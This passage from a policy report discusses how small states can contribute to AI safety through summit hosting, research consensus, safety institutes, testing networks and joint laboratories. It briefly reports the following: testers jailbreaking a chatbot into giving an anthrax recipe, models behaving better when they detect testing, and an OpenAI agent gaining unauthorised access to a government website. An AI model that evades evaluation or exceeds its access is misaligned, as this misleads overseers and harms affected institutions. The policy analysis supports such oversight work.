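The host also pays for rooms, interpreters and security, and it has to admit people it may dislike. In 1988, the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, so the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. A country is of little use as a host for AI talks if it might refuse entry to a Chinese engineer or an American general.

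Between meetings, somebody should keep a list of what participants promised and ask whether they did it. The AI summits have no permanent secretariat for this, so each host starts with new staff and largely new themes. They also have no formal procedure for choosing a host. The previous, current and next hosts form an informal group, and the current host has the decisive say over who comes next, according to papers the Swiss communications and foreign ministries drafted for their cabinet (UVEK and EDA, *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz*, 2026).

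Switzerland's communications minister, Albert Rösti, expressed interest in hosting as early as the first summit. His officials later helped to chair working groups for the Indian summit and budgeted 130,000 francs for the bid, including a stand and an event in New Delhi. Other countries also wanted to host in 2027, and India kept the Swiss waiting until the last weeks. In February 2026, President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would be the venue, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

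### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first meeting, which it called the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain kept the meeting small and the subject narrow. It also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and about thirty governments support. The report now appears regularly and has outlasted everything else the summit produced.

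The Seoul summit of May 2024 covered innovation and inclusion as well as safety. Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed to develop proposals by the next summit on the thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe. Sixteen companies promised to publish by then how they would measure and limit such risks.

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit. According to UVEK and EDA, the Paris meeting of February 2025 was mainly about AI's benefits in fields such as medicine and farming, and about presenting France as a technology centre. Governments competed to promise investments worth hundreds of billions. The thresholds were no longer on the agenda. About 60 countries signed the final statement, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

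One of the seven working groups at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 dealt with safe and trusted AI. The Indian government wanted to bring in developing countries, few of which had attended the earlier meetings. Many of them cared more about getting access to the technology than about safety, as was also the case later at the UN Dialogue.

American politics explains part of this change, but the hosts' own interests explain much of it. Britain wanted a reputation for safety, while France and India wanted investors. A host with different priorities could therefore shift the agenda again, as long as important guests still came.

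These meetings have had a modest effect on companies. The Seoul summit probably achieved the most, because the companies had a specific task and a deadline. Only three of them had published a safety policy for frontier models before the summit, and the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with one by the following March. But the companies wrote the policies themselves, and no summit host checks whether they follow them. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise by releasing a model before publishing the safety information. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The promises led to documents that outsiders can read and criticise, but there is little sign that they have kept a dangerous model off the market.

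### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with AI for Good, a large annual event run by the UN's telecommunication agency, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). In August 2026, the Swiss cabinet (Federal Council, 2026) chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and set two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The cabinet put Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who directed the CERN laboratory until 2025, in charge of carrying out the plan.

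Neither priority mentions catastrophic risk, and the organisers do not seem eager to add it. Rösti told a Swiss audience in September that the summit should above all show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). At the UN Dialogue in July, the threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève aura lieu*. Some commentators hope safety will recede further. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* looks forward to leaving behind polarised debates about "doom or blind acceleration".

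However, the plans can still change. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by OFCOM, the communications office running the preparations, describes the framework as open to new developments and invites governments and researchers to a series of consultations before the summit. The cabinet chose the summit's theme before the Finnish–Norwegian appeal and the Paris Call. Switzerland could now add serious incidents to the programme under "safe use" and point to the governments and companies that have asked for better reporting.

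The host's best opportunity is in the preparatory groups, because ministers who meet for two days can do little more than approve what their officials have finished. The Swiss plan calls for about five groups to prepare declarations or agreements in advance. One group could write a short form for reporting serious AI incidents, and ministers could then name an office in each country to receive completed forms. American officials accept the exchange of good practice, so they might tolerate such a form. The second UN Dialogue meets in New York seven weeks before the summit, and the drafters could try out the form there with a larger group of countries.

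### What a summit costs

The draft budget of December 2025 came to 5.4 million francs, including a 10 percent reserve. By August the estimate had risen to about six million. UVEK and EDA kept the figure low by planning for ministers, whom Geneva receives regularly and with few special arrangements. Inviting heads of government would have added several million francs for protection and protocol. It would also have brought more attention. The two ministries noted that the Seoul meeting made much less of an impression than those at Bletchley Park and in Paris.

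| Meeting | Planned for | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | leaders | about 43 million francs |
| Trump and Kim Jong Un, Singapore, 2018 | two leaders | 16.3 million Singapore dollars, or about 12 million francs |
| Paris, 2025 | leaders | 13 million euros without security, or about 11 million francs |
| Geneva, 2027 | ministers | about 6 million francs |

The British and French figures are Swiss estimates, and the two for Paris come from papers written six months apart.

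Most of the Geneva budget goes on things any trade fair would need, including a million francs for the venue and 600,000 for security. The organisers set aside 575,000 francs for communication and publicity but only 85,000 for the working group meetings, in which officials are supposed to prepare the results. The 85,000 somewhat understates the cost of that preparation, since ministries pay for their officials' time in other ways, but the evening reception for ordinary guests costs almost twice as much, at 155,000 francs.

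The two ministries could cover only about 3.4 million francs, so they looked for partners. By December 2025, companies, cantons, universities and foundations had promised 2.5 million. Under the draft terms, a gold sponsor pays at least 250,000 francs and gets a panel place in the official programme and two seats at a dinner for important guests. The Federal Council insists that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results. But a place on a panel affects what ministers hear, even if sponsors don't influence the declaration. A country that wants to discuss the dangers of companies' products should avoid selling them such places, and most rich small states can afford a sum like two million francs.

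### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore chose a smaller format and invited mainly scientists. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met there to identify which AI safety problems most need research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the participants, who all contributed in a personal capacity. The US participants included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and academics from Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. The Chinese participants worked at Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and AI institutes in Beijing and Shanghai. The list includes no US federal agency, Chinese ministry or large Chinese AI company.

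A committee of eight, with three members from American universities and two from Tsinghua, had written a draft in advance. Participants commented on it in writing and in person, and the committee revised it several times. The participants agreed on three areas of research: better ways to measure how dangerous a system is, better methods for building systems that do what their designers intend, and tools for monitoring a system in use and stopping it if necessary.

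The most useful part of the text for diplomacy is what Tegmark and colleagues call areas of mutual interest, meaning findings that a developer can share with competitors without losing an advantage. Boeing and Airbus compete but share safety information, since a crash makes passengers afraid of all aircraft. In AI, the participants thought that risk thresholds, evaluation methods and some verification techniques might qualify. They left policy out, which made agreement easier because no one had to promise money, publish a result or accept a limit on research.

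So far, the Consensus has been most clearly useful as the basis for a second edition. It is hard to trace any research grant or joint American–Chinese project to the first. But the second meeting, in May 2026, attracted participants the first had missed. Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei took part alongside American companies, as did a research academy belonging to China's industry ministry.

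The participants also went into more practical detail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, on preparing society for attacks and failures, because preventive measures had too often failed. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that an agent should have only the access it needs for its task. The new edition is dated July 2026, the month of the attack on Hugging Face.

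Casper and colleagues observe that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. If so, companies mainly lack a reason to apply what they know, and a list of research priorities cannot give them one. The meetings are more promising as a way to keep researchers in touch. If an engineer at Huawei and one at Anthropic have edited a text together, each at least knows someone to contact at the other company when something goes wrong.

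Another small country could copy the format fairly cheaply. The 2026 secretariat had seven people, four of them from Singapore's media and technology regulator. The others came from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, and the American Future of Life Institute. These partners could recruit on the Chinese and American sides, so Singapore's own officials did not have to know every laboratory.

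### Private talks between rivals

Track-two diplomacy has a long history in arms control. From 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met at the Pugwash conferences and discussed how to detect nuclear tests and why missile defences might speed up the arms race. Historians give the conferences some credit for the limits the superpowers accepted on nuclear testing in 1963 and on missile defence in 1972. The scientists had influence because some of them advised their governments and could explain the other side's reasoning at home.

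Experts on AI have begun similar talks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva twice in 2023. The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI there in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether the private meetings contributed to this, and even a government that pays for such talks may never know what they achieved.

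Hosts can still improve the odds by choosing the right subjects and guests. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student project in Geneva by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, surveyed and interviewed experts on informal diplomacy. It concluded that countries could cooperate soonest on training, incident reporting and a shared vocabulary for risks, because none of these requires revealing sensitive details. It also recommends inviting the engineers who develop models in preference to company lobbyists and diplomats.

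The experts Ebner and colleagues surveyed trusted academics more than companies but doubted that academics could influence the outcome. That doubt applies to Singapore too. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who sat on both steering committees, has advised the Chinese government on AI for years. It is less clear which American participants could persuade the Trump administration. A host should probably look for a few former officials or executives whom the White House still listens to, even if they know less about the science.

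### How three cities became permanent seats

Geneva owes its position as a diplomatic host to Swiss neutrality. Switzerland had stayed out of the First World War, and the victors placed the League of Nations in Geneva. After 1945 the United Nations took over the League's buildings, and disarmament negotiators followed. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a committee there in 1967. Its successor, the Conference on Disarmament, finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and negotiated a ban on nuclear tests until 1996. The city has offered the same facilities ever since, but the conference has not produced another treaty because its members decide by consensus and cannot agree on what to negotiate.

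Austria became neutral in 1955, when the occupying powers left. Two years later, governments chose Vienna as the seat of the new International Atomic Energy Agency because it lay between the two blocs and was acceptable to both. The agency started out in a former hotel. In the 1970s Austria built a large complex for it and other UN bodies, which pay a symbolic rent of one schilling a year, about seven euro cents. The offer later helped attract the organisation that monitors nuclear tests.

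A host country need not be neutral. The Netherlands belonged to NATO when negotiators chose The Hague as the seat of the chemical weapons organisation in 1992, though the Cold War was over by then and the city already had the International Court of Justice. The negotiators wrote the choice into the treaty, which makes it very hard to reverse.

Hosting an organisation's headquarters brings jobs and visitors. It also brings resident diplomats from most of the world, which is more useful to a small state because its officials can try out an idea on twenty governments in a week without travelling. The host's scientists get to know the inspectors and sometimes join them. But the host has no extra vote and cannot protect the organisation from its powerful members. In 2002 the United States persuaded members of the chemical weapons organisation to dismiss its first director-general, José Bustani.

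The host country must also protect the institution from spying. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. An AI institution that kept test results on unreleased models would be an even more attractive target, so a country with a weak security service should not offer to host one.

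Competition to host new bodies is also strong. Switzerland's communications and foreign affairs departments (UVEK and EDA) warned their cabinet that UN headquarters wanted to move parts of digital policy from Geneva to New York, that cities in Europe and the Gulf were trying to attract international organisations, and that American policy was shrinking existing organisations. China has proposed Shanghai for its World AI Cooperation Organization. A newcomer is unlikely to win an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency, if governments ever create one. It would have a better chance with something much smaller that the AI summits need and nobody provides, such as an office of five or six people who keep the summits' records and publish each year which promises governments and companies have kept.

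### Whether a trusted host can act as a broker

ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports that Swiss experts who met in early 2026 to discuss the summit saw their country's strength more in being trusted to convene others and in practical governance than in size. A trusted convener can help because a government may accept a proposal from a third party that it would have to refuse from its rival. In 1993, neither Israel nor the Palestine Liberation Organization could be seen to start talks with the other, so Norwegian researchers and diplomats arranged secret meetings and carried messages until the two sides had a text.

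The United States and China don't need a go-between while their own channel works, but they could need one if relations worsen. In May 2025, at the height of their tariff dispute, Bessent and He Lifeng, who now lead the AI dialogue, met in Geneva. They held later rounds in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. The hosts gave both sides a place to meet when a visit to Washington or Beijing would have looked like weakness, though they did not set the agenda.

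A meeting place can be useful even when the talks fail. Iceland had less than two weeks to prepare for Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in October 1986. They left Reykjavik without an agreement, but a year later they signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles, based partly on their discussions there. Good hosting doesn't guarantee such a result. Singapore ran the 2018 meeting between Trump and Kim smoothly, but North Korea kept its nuclear weapons.

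Hosts who want to keep both sides happy also tend to avoid the hardest subjects. Thomas Schneider, the ambassador who represents Switzerland in international AI talks, said in SATW's *Geneva as a stage* (2026) that a small country cannot impose solutions, so the organisers will concentrate on topics with the broadest possible consensus. This is sensible if the aim is a successful summit, but rivals most need a broker on subjects where they disagree, and an agenda chosen this way is unlikely to include a limit on training dangerous models. Switzerland has particular reason to be careful with the United States, which put a 39 percent tariff on Swiss goods in August 2025 and agreed to lower it to 15 percent only after months of lobbying.

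A host can work around this by keeping the public summit to subjects that everyone accepts and, in the same week, providing a private room for a dozen people who want to discuss thresholds or the inspection of data centres. If those talks go badly, they can remain confidential. Many suitable people will be in Geneva in June 2027, and the private talks would add very little to the cost of the summit.

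### Which countries can host

A summit on frontier AI needs a host to which both Washington and Beijing are willing to send senior people. Among small countries, Switzerland, Singapore and Austria meet this condition most easily. The Emirates do too, though they have a large stake in American data centres. Finland and Norway would look less neutral as chairs because they are NATO members and now lead a campaign on the subject. Costa Rica has in effect shut the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G network, which could make Beijing less willing to attend. Russia stopped regarding Switzerland as neutral in 2022, when the Swiss adopted EU sanctions, but Russia matters less to talks on frontier AI than to talks on weapons.

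A country with a respected university, a reliable visa office and a partner on each side could hold a closed workshop for forty researchers within months, for a small fraction of the Geneva summit's budget. Governments that want to host a summit will have to wait until at least 2029, because Switzerland is hosting in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028. The Emirates will probably have the most say in who hosts next.

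## Testing AI models and doing safety research

Governments have set up AI safety institutes to test which AI models are dangerous. Britain founded the first in November 2023. A small country can start one without a treaty or a summit, and researchers anywhere can use any good test it publishes. But American and Chinese companies decide who gets access to their best models before release, and Britain already does far more testing than a small country could afford.

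### How an institute tests a model

An institute first needs access to a model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its answers, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights secret, and outsiders can use these closed models only through the company's servers. To test a closed model before release, or without its usual safeguards, an institute needs an agreement with the developer.

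Evaluators choose a question, such as whether the model could help an untrained person grow a dangerous pathogen, and design tasks to answer it. They also have to get the best performance out of the model. A model that fails at first may succeed with clearer instructions, more attempts or a tool such as a web browser, so a careless test makes it look safer than it is. People or other AI models score the answers, and the evaluators read the logs to check whether a failure was caused by a broken tool rather than the model's lack of ability.

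The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute testing the safeguards of a chatbot that had refused to list the ingredients for anthrax. They used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Other tests measure what a model can do when it cooperates. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need.

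Finally, the institute reports to the developer and to its own government, and publishes what it safely can. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about methods, but would withhold dangerous test questions and details of successful attacks on safeguards. Publishing the questions could help criminals, and developers might train later models on them, which would spoil the test.

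| Work | Computing power | Developer's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a closed model that is on the market | little, because it runs on the company's servers | needed in practice, because the company can close the account |
| Testing a closed model before release | little | needed |
| Testing an open-weight model | up to a large server or two, which an institute can rent | not needed |
| Studying the inside of an open-weight model | from one server to a small cluster | not needed |
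| Learning how a company trained a closed model | none | needed, and not even the British institute has it |

A small country can therefore afford the computing power for most tests. Skilled people are harder to find. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, and money cannot easily solve that problem. The British institute is studying it, but until it is solved, evaluators can be more confident when they find a danger than when they find none.

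### Budgets and staff

Britain's institute is much larger than the others. It has more than 100 technical staff, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it another £120 million in October. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, put its annual budget at 120 million Australian dollars, about sixteen times the yearly average for Australia's own institute. The Canadian figures below come from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) and Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, and the Norwegian one from Ruud (2026), in *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?*

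| Country | Published funding |
|---|---|
| Britain | £360 million as of May 2026, and £120 million more announced in October |
| Canada | 50 million Canadian dollars over five years from 2024, and 50 million more announced in June 2026 |
| Australia | 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years |
| United States | about 10 million US dollars in 2026 |
| Norway | 45.1 million kroner proposed for AI Norway in 2027 |

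AI Norway also helps businesses and public agencies use AI, so only part of its money is available for testing. Even the whole sum would pay for only perhaps 25 specialists, with nothing left for computing. Singapore built its institute on a university centre that started in 2022 with 50 million Singapore dollars for research on digital trust in general, so that figure also overstates its spending on AI safety. No comparable figure seems to be public for Kenya.

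Canada's arrangement would suit a small country better than Britain's. A small office in the industry ministry handles policy and international contacts, while researchers elsewhere do the science. CIFAR, a research charity, awards grants to university groups, and the National Research Council carries out projects the government chooses. By late 2025 there were ten small grants, two larger research networks and 13 council projects. The government doesn't have to recruit a hundred specialists, and the researchers keep their university posts even if a minister loses interest.

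However, the money can go to research that has little to do with catastrophic risk. One of the two Canadian networks studies fake evidence in court, and the other studies bias against dialects. The council's projects include deepfake detection and safe robots as well as autonomous agents. This work may be useful to Canadians, but little of it would help prevent a pandemic or a loss of control over AI. A government with a tenth of the money should name the risks it wants studied before it asks for applications.

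### The international network

Ten institutes and government offices cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, two more than Miailhe counted. Singapore is the only one with fewer than ten million people, and China is not a member. The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members renamed it at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain became coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The new name leaves out "safety", as do the current names of the British and American institutes.

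Members have run three joint tests, and Singapore has had a leading part in all of them. In the first test, in November 2024, they tested one open-weight model with two sets of software, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. The Singapore AI Safety Institute explains that each institute documented its choices so that the others could see how differences in method changed the results. This matters because two governments that get different results from the same model need to know whether they have found a danger or a difference in settings.

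In the second exercise, in February 2025, the institutes tested whether safeguards worked in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as the exercise's leaders and six other members as participants. The United States did not take part. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* lists five categories of test: violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

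The participants tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. An AI model scored the answers, and people who spoke the languages checked them. Safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the gaps varied with the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied by language, so an institute that relied on it alone could have missed failures. Literal translations sometimes lost the meaning that made a request harmful. These results matter beyond the countries where people speak the languages, because if a model refuses a request in English but agrees in Telugu, a criminal anywhere can have the request translated.

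In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports that Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The institutes gave the agents tasks from public test collections, and were more interested in how to run such tests than in ranking the models. An evaluator has to read an agent's whole sequence of actions, because the agent can reach a harmless result through dangerous steps or fail only because a simulated website did not work.

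None of the three exercises tested whether models could help with biological weapons, and only the last came close to testing for loss of control. They mainly produced better testing methods. The members used some of these in their first joint guidance, which they completed around a meeting in Seoul this year. It explains how outside evaluators can choose tests, get the best performance out of a model and keep results comparable. A companion paper by the French institute, on what to do with few resources, may be more useful to a small country. It advises evaluators to first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then to start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something.

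### Where a small country could specialise

A new institute with ten people could not repeat Britain's programme, but it could do one thing well, and the most obvious choice is testing models in its own language. It could also draw on the country's immigrant communities to test other languages. Canada has tested models in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, none of which is an official language there. Companies have some interest in such work. In 2023, OpenAI worked with volunteers in Iceland, which has fewer than 400,000 people, to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. However, that work improved the product, while a safety finding may delay it or make it more expensive.

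A small nation can do more with open-weight models because nobody can refuse it access to them. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. An institute that tests each important open-weight model within a week of release could tell hospitals and power companies everywhere which attacks criminals can now attempt. It could not undo the release, since people keep their copies. But its work would fill a gap, because the best-funded institutes spend much of their time on closed models that only they can access. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both come from Chinese companies, which might take criticism from Singapore or Switzerland more seriously than from Washington.

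Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, is a more ambitious choice. Researchers record the activity inside a model when it gives an answer, change that activity, and see whether the answer changes as expected. If they can identify the activity associated with deception, they may be able to catch a model that behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. The work requires access to the model's weights, so researchers outside the AI companies do it on open-weight models. A good university group can make progress with modest computing power. However, nobody knows how well methods that work on smaller models will work on the largest ones, and a country could fund such a group for five years without getting a usable tool.

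Protecting its own infrastructure is the easiest specialism for a government to explain to voters. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website containing health statistics, according to Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026). Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December Canada gave its institute two million dollars for research on cyber defence, days after an attack on federal systems affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026) announced an expert group that will work quickly to assess what AI means for Norway's basic security interests.

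Such work is mostly national defence, but some of it helps other countries too. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. A small team that finds and repairs flaws in free software like PHP protects every country that uses it, whereas a team that only strengthens its tax authority's firewall protects just its own country.

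Some governments may prefer to fund researchers without starting an institute. The Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend, had £27 million and 60 projects by February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute, or at most £450,000 per project on average. Canada joined with a partnership worth one million Canadian dollars (Government of Canada, 2025), an amount most rich small countries could match. The British side already finds and judges applicants, so a donor needs hardly any staff. A donor could also ask for the next call for proposals to include a neglected question of its choice, perhaps from the list in the Singapore Consensus.

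### Nominating experts to the International AI Safety Report

A small nation can contribute to the science with only one person's time, by nominating a member of the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 independent experts worked on the report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. They include panel members nominated by more than 30 countries, according to Australia's AI Safety Institute. Each government names someone, usually a scientist or a senior official, to read the drafts and send comments. Bengio and the writers decide what goes in, so a government cannot veto a finding. Ireland, New Zealand and Singapore have all had nominees on the panel.

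When a small country nominates someone to review drafts of an international report on AI safety, a person who has tested models will be more useful than whichever official is free. They can point out when a claim rests on one weak experiment. A nominee without that experience is more likely to focus on getting their country mentioned. The country could also give its nominee two young researchers for the months when drafts circulate, so that they can check one chapter thoroughly. The chapter on loss of control would be a good choice because the evidence changes quickly and few national experts follow it. Their comments could improve a report that ministries in many countries use, for less than the cost of a single test programme.

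### What Norway can borrow from Britain

On 12 November 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed a joint statement in Oslo. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* commits them to "explore collaboration" in six areas, including computing infrastructure, military AI and research funding. In another of the six, the AI Security Institute and AI Norway are to share good practice in security and testing and exchange knowledge about what advanced models can do. The two countries' cybersecurity agencies are to help with the cyber part.

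This could be more useful to Norway than several years of its own testing. Britain has access to some models that Norwegians will not be allowed to use, and it has already made the mistakes that a new institute would make. But the statement creates no legal obligations and specifies no amount of funding, and everything in it depends on "available resources". Britain's agreements with companies may also prevent it from sharing the results Norway most wants.

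Australia got somewhat more from Britain in May. According to the UK government, its memorandum provides for joint research into emerging risks and opens the way to staff exchanges. The Norwegian statement doesn't mention exchanges, which would be the most useful addition. Two Norwegian engineers who spent a year in London would come home knowing how to run a test, whom to call and which published results to distrust. In return, Norway would have to offer something the British lack, or it would soon become one more small partner asking for briefings. It could, for example, test open-weight models.

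Norway could also share what it learns with its neighbours. It will chair Nordic–Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 and has made frontier AI safety its main topic, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The eight countries together have about 34 million people, and none belongs to the network in its own right, though six are represented through the EU. One could run tests in the region's languages, another could track open-weight models and a third could study biological risks. They would need to agree on who does what before each founds its own institute.

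Ruud, who has worked in IT for about 30 years, complains that he can see what AI Norway will spend its money on but has trouble seeing what will be better in Norway afterwards. The same complaint would apply to the British partnership. Both governments could answer the complaint by promising something people can check, such as one joint test of a named open-weight model, with results published before the Geneva summit in June 2027.

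### Pooling money in a joint laboratory

A "CERN for AI", with many countries paying for one large laboratory, would cost far more. Its supporters want very different things from it. *Capability club*, from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations, proposes that the EU, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and others share the cost of developing frontier AI. The United States and China together released 73 leading models in 2024, while all other countries combined released 13. The think tank fears that countries without their own models will have to accept whatever terms Washington or Beijing sets.

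Countries that rely on foreign AI models have reason to fear losing access to them. In June, the United States restricted the most advanced models to its own nationals, and Australian researchers and companies lost access, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests*. A joint laboratory would give its members something that a foreign government could not cut off.

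The main objection to a public laboratory is that it could add another competitor to a race that is already hard to slow down. ECFR wants the partners to "challenge the dominance" of American and Chinese laboratories, which would require them to quickly train models as capable as the ones people worry about. The existing companies might then cut more corners to stay ahead. Supporters can answer that a public laboratory would be more careful than a private one. It might be at first, but ministers who had paid billions would want results, and a laboratory that kept falling behind would be under pressure to relax its rules.

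*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a single laboratory that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below 10²⁴ computing operations per training run, a hundredth of the threshold California's law now sets for frontier models. The laboratory would study how to control powerful systems and maintain a way to shut down dangerous ones in an emergency. With no rivals, it would have no reason to hurry. But the United States and China would first have to close down their own companies' most valuable projects. Concentrating the technology in one place would also make mistakes there, or a takeover by a powerful member, more dangerous.

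Canada and Germany have chosen something between the two. In September they gave 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). Its researchers are building Scientist AI, a system meant to monitor AI agents and stop them from doing harm. LawZero sells nothing and is not trying to build the most capable model, so it puts less pressure on rivals. Some of what it learns could still help others build stronger systems, and nobody has yet shown that such a monitor would work on an agent cleverer than itself.

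A small country could offer to help fund an international AI laboratory only if the founding agreement bars the laboratory from training models beyond the current frontier and requires it to share its safety methods with everyone. A few small members that insist on these terms together, early on, have a better chance of getting them than one that raises them after the laboratory is built.

### Whether another institute would make a difference

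There is no well-known case of a small institute finding a catastrophic danger that the British or the Americans had missed. The language tests come closest, because a programme in English alone would not have found the gaps. Repeating a test can be worthwhile too. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April because of the model's hacking abilities, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that received it for testing, so other governments had to rely on Britain's findings. A second opinion would have been useful, but a small institute is unlikely to be given such a model. It can repeat tests on open-weight models without asking permission, and this is also the easiest way to build a reputation that might persuade a company to give it access later.

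Keeping staff is a problem even for the institute in London. Apart from senior leaders, its employees earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar offers from companies to work there, often for a limited "tour of duty". A small country will usually pay less and have fewer people to replace those who leave. An institute of six that loses its two best engineers may have to stop testing. Sharing posts with universities helps, and so does choosing a subject narrow enough for a new doctoral student to learn in a year. Some people may stay for the work itself, particularly if they already want to live in the country.

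Whether companies act on test results depends partly on who reports them. Xander Davies, who leads the British team that attacks safeguards, says companies try to fix the weaknesses his team finds and report back. His institute has also found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and most of those models are on sale. Testers evidently keep finding new weaknesses after companies repair old ones, and the institute has no power to delay a release. Australia plans to legally require companies to allow independent evaluations, with its own institute supplying the expertise, but a much smaller country could hardly do the same alone.

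OpenAI took about three months to tell the Australian government that its agent had entered an official website, and a smaller country can't expect to be told sooner. An institute in Tallinn or Reykjavik that finds a serious flaw would therefore do well to send it to the developer and the British institute on the same day, with everything they need to reproduce it. If nothing happens within a month or two, it could publish the result, without the dangerous details, in the shared repository that the Paris signatories have promised, where the developer's customers can read it.

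## Developing ways to verify an agreement

A safety institute can find out whether a model is dangerous if somebody gives it access, but it cannot find out whether a rival government is secretly training a more dangerous one. Governments would need other methods for that, and the institution proposed in the Finnish–Norwegian appeal could not "enable verification" without them. Small states have twice helped to develop such methods for nuclear weapons. Sweden led the group that worked out how countries could jointly detect underground tests, and Norway worked with Britain on ways to confirm that a warhead had been dismantled. Governments put the Swedish-led work into a treaty after twenty years, but they have not yet used the work on warheads in one.

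### Why rivals need proof

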